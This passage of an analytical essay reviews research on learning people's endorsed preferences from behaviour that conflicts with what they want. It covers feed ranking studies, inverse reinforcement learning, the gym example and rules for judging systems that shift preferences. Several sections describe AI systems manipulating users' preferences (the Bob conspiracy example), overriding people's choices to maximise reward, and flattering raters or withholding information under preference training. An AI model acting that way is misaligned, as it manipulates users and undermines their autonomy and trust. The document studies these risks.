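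Epstein and colleagues think replies may be the reason. The posts that people liked or reposted generally fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to argue. Code that the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who keeps arguing with posts she hates could see more of them. The evidence on individual behaviour is limited to fewer than a thousand likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and the study didn't test whether replying changes the feed. If the explanation is right, though, a system could learn more about people's values by giving more weight to whom they follow and less to whom they argue with, without asking them about their ideals.

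The size of the gap also depends on what researchers ask. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose the values they wanted in their feeds, and the resulting order of posts showed no correlation with the engagement-based order. Milli and colleagues asked people about particular tweets and found that the algorithm did slightly better than a list of the latest ones. People may favour wisdom in general and still want to see individual posts that don't reflect it, such as jokes about football.

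*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), the largest recent field experiment on ranking, changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months to promote content that the researchers classed as prosocial. Because the researchers chose the standard, the experiment could show whether such a feed is good for people or for society, but not whether it is the feed people wish they wanted.

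### Asking people as they scroll

Most people who could adjust their feeds never do, or do it once and forget. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension meant to solve this for YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts. A user writes down what she would like to see more of or avoid. While she watches, the extension occasionally asks whether a video fits her description, and suggests new preferences. For example, if she watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest avoiding such clips. It then removes and inserts videos, and imitates the behaviour of someone with those preferences so that YouTube's algorithm adapts.

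Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people for ten days. Some used a manual version, in which they had to write their preferences and update the feed themselves. People with the full version revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, while almost nobody with the manual version revised theirs. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49% of the feed and 59% of viewing time with the full version, compared with 20% and 21% with the manual one.

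These figures are rough because they come from only 15 people. But they suggest that people will watch what they have asked for when it is shown to them, and that not adjusting a feed is poor evidence of being happy with it. A user who asks to avoid video games may do so because she finds the clips too hard to resist, which would be closer to an unwanted desire than anything in the news study, but she might equally find them dull.

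As in the junk food experiment, the suggestions could also create some of the wishes the extension records. A user who agrees to avoid game clips may have recognised a wish she already had, or she may have adopted the one suggested to her.

### Chatbots that people like less over time

A chatbot can learn from people's ratings as a feed learns from their clicks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how well first impressions predict later ones. They directly adjusted a language model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

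In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points. People also felt increasingly sad when conversations ended, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, which made them more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of conversation had no detectable benefit for psychological or social health.

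Kirk and colleagues compare this to the separation of wanting from liking in addiction research. The comparison is suggestive, but the changes were small, and the rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Nobody asked participants whether they wanted to be rid of their desire to keep talking. Someone can miss a chatbot that she now finds less exciting and not mind missing it.

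The fall in ratings matters for value learning whether or not anyone disowned the desire. Developers often train models on people's reactions to short conversations, and in this trial such reactions overstated how engaging people would find a warm chatbot after a month. Ratings that people give right after reading a single ideal recommendation could likewise overstate how engaging they would find such recommendations over time.

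### Users who wish a platform did not exist

Some people who complain about an app want their peers to leave it too. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students first priced giving up their own accounts while everyone else kept theirs, then giving them up while the other participating students at their university also left. Finally, they said whether they would want to be paid, or would pay, to have all the participating students deactivate, including themselves. The figures are averages for students who used the platform.

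| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | would want $59 | would want $47 |
| To leave when the others are leaving too | would want $40 | would want $36 |
| To have everyone leave, themselves included | would pay $28 | would pay $10 |

By this measure, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would be better off if the platform didn't exist. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked them why they still used it, the most common reason was fear of missing out. Students put a positive value on map apps in the same kind of exercise, so they didn't simply dislike technology. The prices for everyone leaving are less certain than the others, because the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and the students thought this far from certain.

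This situation can arise even if no one has a self-control problem or an unwanted desire. A student may enjoy TikTok, use it as much as she planned and not mind wanting it, yet wish that nobody had it. The woman with the phone at 1 a.m. may be glad that the platform exists but tired of wanting to look at it. Both might say "I wish I weren't on this", so a system that learned from their words could easily treat them alike.

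The woman might be relieved if her desire weakened. But if a system steered the student but not her friends away from TikTok, it would give her an outcome she wanted to be paid $59 to accept. It could serve her better by helping her and her friends leave together.

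## Inferring endorsed preferences from inconsistent behaviour

Premise 4 is that a learning system can recover someone's wish to be rid of a desire without distorting it. The news recommender that served people's ideal preferences partly did this, but its makers had asked people directly what they would ideally like to read. Many systems have to learn mostly from what people do, and someone with an unwanted desire often acts on it.

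### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores the results of an agent's actions, and the agent learns to act in ways that earn a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's actions and infers the reward she is pursuing. From a driver's behaviour, it might infer how much she cares about speed and how much about keeping clear of lorries. This is more useful than copying her movements, because the system can then act sensibly on roads she has never driven.

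The inference depends on a model of how people choose. Researchers usually assume that people pick the best option for themselves apart from random mistakes, and that worse mistakes are rarer. Under this model, a smoker who buys cigarettes on 19 days out of 20 is making a mistake on the day she doesn't buy them.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that many human failures are systematic rather than random. One example is a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system could predict his smoking almost perfectly and still be wrong about what he values. This matters because companies often judge such systems by their predictions. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change*, recommender systems have largely stopped using people's ratings because ratings predict behaviour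 less well than past behaviour does. By that standard, the smoker's wish to quit is poor data because he keeps smoking.

### The café and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues therefore built a model that infers people's values, beliefs and biases together. It works in four steps:

1. Imagine a large range of possible people. They differ in how much they value each restaurant in a small town, which ones they think are open, how steeply they discount the future and how often they slip. Some are time-consistent, some naive and some sophisticated.
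2. Calculate how likely each of them would be to take the route that the real person took.
3. Give more weight to those who would have been more likely to take it.
4. Add up the weight of everyone who values one restaurant above another.

In one example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose she is naive and discounts hyperbolically, so that something worth 10 is worth 10 / (1 + *t*) when it is *t* minutes away. The donut shop is three minutes from her starting point and the café is five. If a donut is worth 10 to her, it is worth 2.5 when she sets out, while the café is worth a sixth of its full value, so she heads for the café only if its full value is above 15. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 10 and the café, now two minutes away, is worth a third of its full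 value, so she goes in only if that full value is below 30. Her behaviour therefore implies that she values the café between one and a half and three times as much as a donut.

Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She knows what would happen at the donut shop, so she takes a longer route that avoids it. A model that allowed only random slips would have to treat her detour as a mistake.

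In the hardest case, the same person makes three trips. She eats donuts on two of them, and on the third she takes Beth's longer route to the café. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, even though she chose donuts more often, because someone who simply preferred donuts would have had little reason to take the longer route. Suppose a café lover who is prone to temptation had a 2% chance of making these three trips, and a donut lover who sometimes slips had a 1.4% chance. If both kinds of people were equally common, the probability that she was a café lover would be 2 / (2 + 1.4), or 0.59. If slips were rarer and the donut lover's chance was 0.7%, the probability would be 0.74. Evans and colleagues likewise found that the probability rose when they assumed that frequent slips were less likely.

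A probability of 0.59 is weak support for overruling two choices out of three. Evans and colleagues compared it with the judgements of 50 people who saw the same trips. Of these people, 54% thought she preferred the café, which is indistinguishable from an even split given the margin of error of seven percentage points.

Temptation is also only one possible explanation for a single trip. In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations of a route like Alice's or Beth's, knowing nothing else about the person. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, Alice may not have known about another donut shop nearer to her starting point, and Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed.

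Using human judgement as the standard has another problem. Knobe argues that observers tend to credit people with desires the observers themselves approve of. If he is right, they may think Alice really prefers the vegetarian café because they think she should. Researchers could test this by having her pass a salad bar on her way to buy donuts. The model starts with the same range of possible values for every restaurant, so it would treat the two cases alike, but the human judges might not.

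We would learn little about unwanted desires even from a correct answer, because none of the quantities this model estimates represents a wish to be rid of a desire. In the model, someone prefers the café if she would choose it when delay made no difference to her. She might still be very fond of donuts and not want to stop craving them.

### A gym membership

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, asked how much a system could learn from such behaviour if it had unlimited data. In their main example, a woman can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can exercise or go home. Buying is worth −1 to her, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home is worth 0. She discounts something *t* steps away by 1 / (1 + *t*), so before she buys, the whole plan is worth

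−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

The plan is better than going home. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Now going home is better. What she does depends on how she deals with this conflict:

- If she is resolute, she sticks to the plan she made at the start. She buys the membership and exercises.
- If she is naive, she buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home.
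- If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she wouldn't exercise, so she saves her money and goes home straight away.

The sophisticated woman behaves exactly like someone who sees no point in exercise. With the other numbers unchanged, she would go straight home if the benefits were worth any amount below 32, including zero. The naive woman's unused membership is better evidence of what she values, because she would buy it and not use it only if the benefits were worth between 27 and 32.

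People don't always make the same choice, and how often they depart from their usual one is also evidence. Skalse and Abate allow for this. They assume that the system knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation, how she discounts the future and how prone she is to slips. They also assume that the task ends within a fixed number of steps. Under these assumptions, they prove three results.

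Two sets of values produce the same behaviour in a naive or sophisticated person exactly when, in any given situation, switching from one set to the other changes the worth of all the available actions by the same amount. This result does not give the exact condition for resolute people.

The second result concerns a system meant to act on someone's values without copying her impatience. For any two ways of discounting that differ at some point within the length of the task, there is some task in which every set of values has a counterpart. Both sets produce the same behaviour in the person the system observes, but they produce different behaviour in someone who discounts the other way.

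The third result shows that such twins exist in almost every task if two conditions hold. The two ways of discounting must differ in how much weight they give the next step compared with the present one, and the person's actions must affect her chance of reaching some later situation before the task ends.

The gym example is simple enough to construct twins by hand:

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits | Total if she exercises |
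|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values exercise | −1 | −16 | 30 | 13 |
| Her twin if both are sophisticated | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Her twin if both are naive | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

For a sophisticated woman with either of the first two sets of values, exercising is worth −1 once she has a membership, and buying one is worth −1 because she expects not to use it. With a common setting for how often people slip, she would exercise on about 27% of the occasions when she had a membership, with either set. But if delay made no difference, she should join and exercise if she had the first set, and stay away if she had the second. The naive woman's twin likes owning a membership and gets nothing from exercise, so she would do best to buy one and not exercise. A system that inferred the wrong set of values could spend years helping someone avoid the gym when she wished she went.

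The theorems don't imply that the twins are equally plausible. Few people enjoy owning a gym membership for its own sake, so a system could reasonably start by doubting that explanation. It could also infer the person's preferences from whether she accepts a commitment device. If the gym offered a membership that somehow guaranteed she would exercise, the sophisticated woman who values exercise would pay a little extra for it, since the plan is worth 1 to her at the start, while her twin would refuse.

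### When the biases are unknown too

Skalse and Abate take as given how the person discounts and how often she slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by the reward she is pursuing and a "planner", which includes all her biases and turns the reward into actions. The system's only data are her actions, and any reward is consistent with them if paired with a suitable planner.

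At least three strange accounts therefore fit everything a smoker ever does:

1. She is perfectly rational, and values doing exactly what she does.
2. She values nothing, and acts as she does for no reason.
3. She always does the opposite of what she values, and so gets everything wrong.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out, and show that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. Each of the three accounts needs little more than a description of the smoker's behaviour. A realistic account is probably longer, because it also has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. For instance, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than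 what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves the length about the same, so a system can't use simplicity to work out even whether the smoker is for or against smoking.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic accounts are longer but don't prove it, and their other results assume a reasonable programming language. They also don't conclude that nobody can know what anyone wants. People often agree about when others are being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a learning system needs some too. The café model assumes that people are nearly rational apart from discounting, false beliefs and slips.

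In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to the ways economists clean up preference data. Some economists leave out choices made under addiction, and others add people's preferences about their preferences. Either way, someone has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and they can't infer that from the choices alone. Edelman and colleagues would rather build an account of what values are into the system from the start, but they acknowledge that such approaches are still mostly theoretical.

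### What other evidence can add

Surveys, commitment contracts and reports after recovery can supply some of the missing assumptions. These are also behaviour, so a system still has to interpret them, but the assumption that people usually mean what they say is much easier to defend than the assumption that they value whatever they buy.

To learn from a survey answer, the system must assume that the person is sincere and is talking about the desire, not just the behaviour. The coffee experiment supports the first assumption in a case where nobody had much reason to pretend. The second fails for most existing surveys, because they ask smokers about quitting and phone users about time spent on their phones. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. In one study they cite, some people changed their minds about which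 choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

If people signed commitment contracts only when the contracts would help them, signing would distinguish the sophisticated gym-goer from her twin. But the gym study showed that many people sign contracts that wouldn't help them. The behaviour change premium is reliable only for groups, but it could justify a starting guess that a new member would like to exercise more than she expects to. The system should be ready to abandon that guess.

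Using people's reports after recovery assumes that they can judge their earlier selves fairly. This assumption is safer if researchers also asked them before treatment.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest also using evidence about the process that produces the behaviour. They imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want him to win, and have judged from his manner that his cards are better. If we could see whether she was calculating odds or studying his face, we could tell which outcome she wanted. Research on dopamine and craving similarly examines the process behind drug use, though it can't show whether users want the craving gone.

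Combining several kinds of evidence helps because each can be wrong for a different reason. A smoker might exaggerate in a survey, sign a contract by mistake or look back too fondly on her decision to quit, but she is unlikely to do all three. But the devout young man who wants to lose his attraction to men would also say so repeatedly and pay for help. Agreement between sources makes it more likely that the system has identified his wish correctly, but not that he would still want this after reflection.

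### When the system changes the person

A system that acts on what it has learned about a person's values may change those values, which this section has so far treated as fixed. It may also take decisions away from people in order to serve them better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person isn't fully rational, a system that maximises her reward can always gain by overriding her choices. Once it is confident that a smoker values being free of cigarettes, it does better by stopping her from buying them than by reminding her of her reasons for quitting. Their mathematics doesn't include a person's interest in running her own life, so the system isn't penalised for overriding her.

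*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to describe systems that change people's preferences. At each step, the person has a "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines how they judge what happens. The system's actions can change both that state and the world. This leaves open which state should be used to judge the system.

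In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure at +100. Over three exposures the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period have a similar incentive.

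The numbers alone don't show that this is bad for Bob. A child might hate her first piano lesson and love all the later ones, and her scores could be the same as his. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own example, which a different story can turn into a case of welcome influence. They compare eight rules for judging a system and find a weakness in each:

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
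|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores all their earlier objections |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Rules out helping them improve on that |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with no influence on how they change | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
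| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | One version's objection can block everything |

Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is an example of the privileged rule. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is the most cautious rule. It lets a system act only if every version of the person would find the results at least as good as the results of doing nothing.

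That caution causes problems when people have desires they want to be rid of. Suppose a smoker hates her craving but could be influenced into becoming a contented smoker, who would want the system to leave her cigarettes alone. Under ParetoUD, that possible future preference can prevent the system from giving her the help she is asking for now. The natural-shifts rule has a similar problem, because without the system she would probably go on smoking.

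Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to put the natural-shifts idea into practice in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They approximated "no system" with a recommender that picks items at random, and penalised other recommenders for moving simulated users' preferences away from where the random one would have left them. Without the penalty, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one trained for short-term engagement did so to a lesser degree. The penalised version avoided this and still produced engagement, but they tested it only on simulated users.

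### Asking people how they want to change

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin object in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that penalising a recommender for moving people's preferences away from their natural course also discourages changes they would welcome. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender that gradually won him over with mushroom recipes would be penalised, even though he would be grateful. Ashton and Franklin conclude that the system has to learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences.

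A person can have three kinds of preference about their own preferences. They may like or dislike having a preference now, may want to have a different one in future, and may care how any change comes about. A man who hopes to lose his taste for gambling might be happy to lose it by reading about the odds, but object if an app removed it by quietly making him anxious.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people how an item might change them and ask for their consent, much as film classifications warn viewers what a film contains. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. Someone who sees that the system has inferred a love of 1970s musicals could correct it, and it would then treat the evenings she spent watching them as an exception. A smoker could use the same screen to confirm that she has cravings and say that she wishes she didn't.

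Consent of this kind requires the system to predict its own effects, and few people would read a warning before every video. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a system obeying people's meta-preferences could change those first, and then alter the original preferences with permission. They don't know how easy this would be. They cite the view that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but the junk food experiment suggests that a little made-up feedback can shift them.

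### Endorsement at the end

The 2026 proposal *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, tries to limit this sort of influence. It would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only if the system does not increase conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper values, shift her preferences too far from what they would otherwise have become, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

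A further constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that when the person looks back at the end of a chosen period, her dissatisfaction with what happened does not exceed a set limit. Kanwal and Tran put the test at the end because people can regret what they wanted at the time and come to value what they found burdensome. But by then the system has helped to shape the person making the judgment.

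Suppose the smoker rates her dissatisfaction from 0 to 10 and the limit is 3. One system spends a year helping her quit. She no longer smokes, but she still has cravings and misses her cigarette breaks, and she rates her dissatisfaction at 4. A second system spends the year persuading her that smoking is part of who she is. She still smokes but no longer minds wanting to, and she rates her dissatisfaction at 1, so only the second system passes.

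The other constraints might not stop it:

- **Conflict.** Her craving and her wish to lose it are at odds, so removing either one restores harmony. The wish may well be easier to remove.
- **Accurate beliefs.** The system needn't say anything false. It can keep reminding her that cigarettes got her through her divorce and that she has failed to quit four times.
- **Limited influence.** If the measure treats all preferences alike, reducing her objection to the craving from 8 to 2 counts as the same amount of change as reducing the craving from 8 to 2. A limit loose enough to let a system cure her craving would also let it talk her out of wanting a cure.
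- **Open options.** This applies when the system is unsure what she wants, and by the end of the year she says clearly that she is content.

Kanwal and Tran present their constraints as a sketch and leave open how to measure each of these quantities. They also acknowledge that limiting influence relative to what would happen without intervention is inadequate for problems such as addiction, where a person's existing course may already be harmful.

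An obvious fix is to require the smoker's approval at the start as well. She would never have agreed to a year of persuasion to accept her craving, so the second system would fail the test. But the same rule would let the devout young man refuse any conversation that could reconcile him to his attraction, including one that only corrected false beliefs about gay people's lives. Ceasing to mind the desire may be the better outcome for him, and a test applied only at the end would allow it.

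A person's approval before or after a change therefore isn't enough, and we also have to judge how the change came about. A system that gave the young man accurate information and let him draw his own conclusions seems different from one that wore the smoker down. People's preferences about how they change could help to distinguish such cases, provided the system recorded those preferences before it started and didn't try to alter them.

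### What developers aim for

Some developers already say that their models should take account of what users would endorse on reflection. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the character and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to consider users' long-term well-being as well as their immediate wishes, and accepts reliance on Claude where the person would endorse it on reflection. The company acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document.

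An aim stated in words still has to be interpreted. Edelman and colleagues group AI constitutions with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave. Both describe values in ordinary language, without committing to what values are or how they fit together, and rely on the model to make sense of them. The phrase "on reflection" doesn't specify what counts as reflection, or whether a smoker should reflect before or after a year of talking to the model. A model usually has to guess what a person would endorse from a conversation or two.

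Training can also undermine the stated aim. Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers, then train it to produce the kind those people prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the final rule in their table, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. The model can then earn a better rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out something they would have wanted to know.

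Ratings given soon after a conversation can also miss later regret. In the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, first impressions faded, but nobody asked participants whether they wished they had skipped the earlier conversations. A developer could ask users to rate a conversation on the day and again a month later, once they had acted on the advice or forgotten it, and train the model on the second rating. This would catch some regrets, but a model that had changed what its users approve of would still score well.
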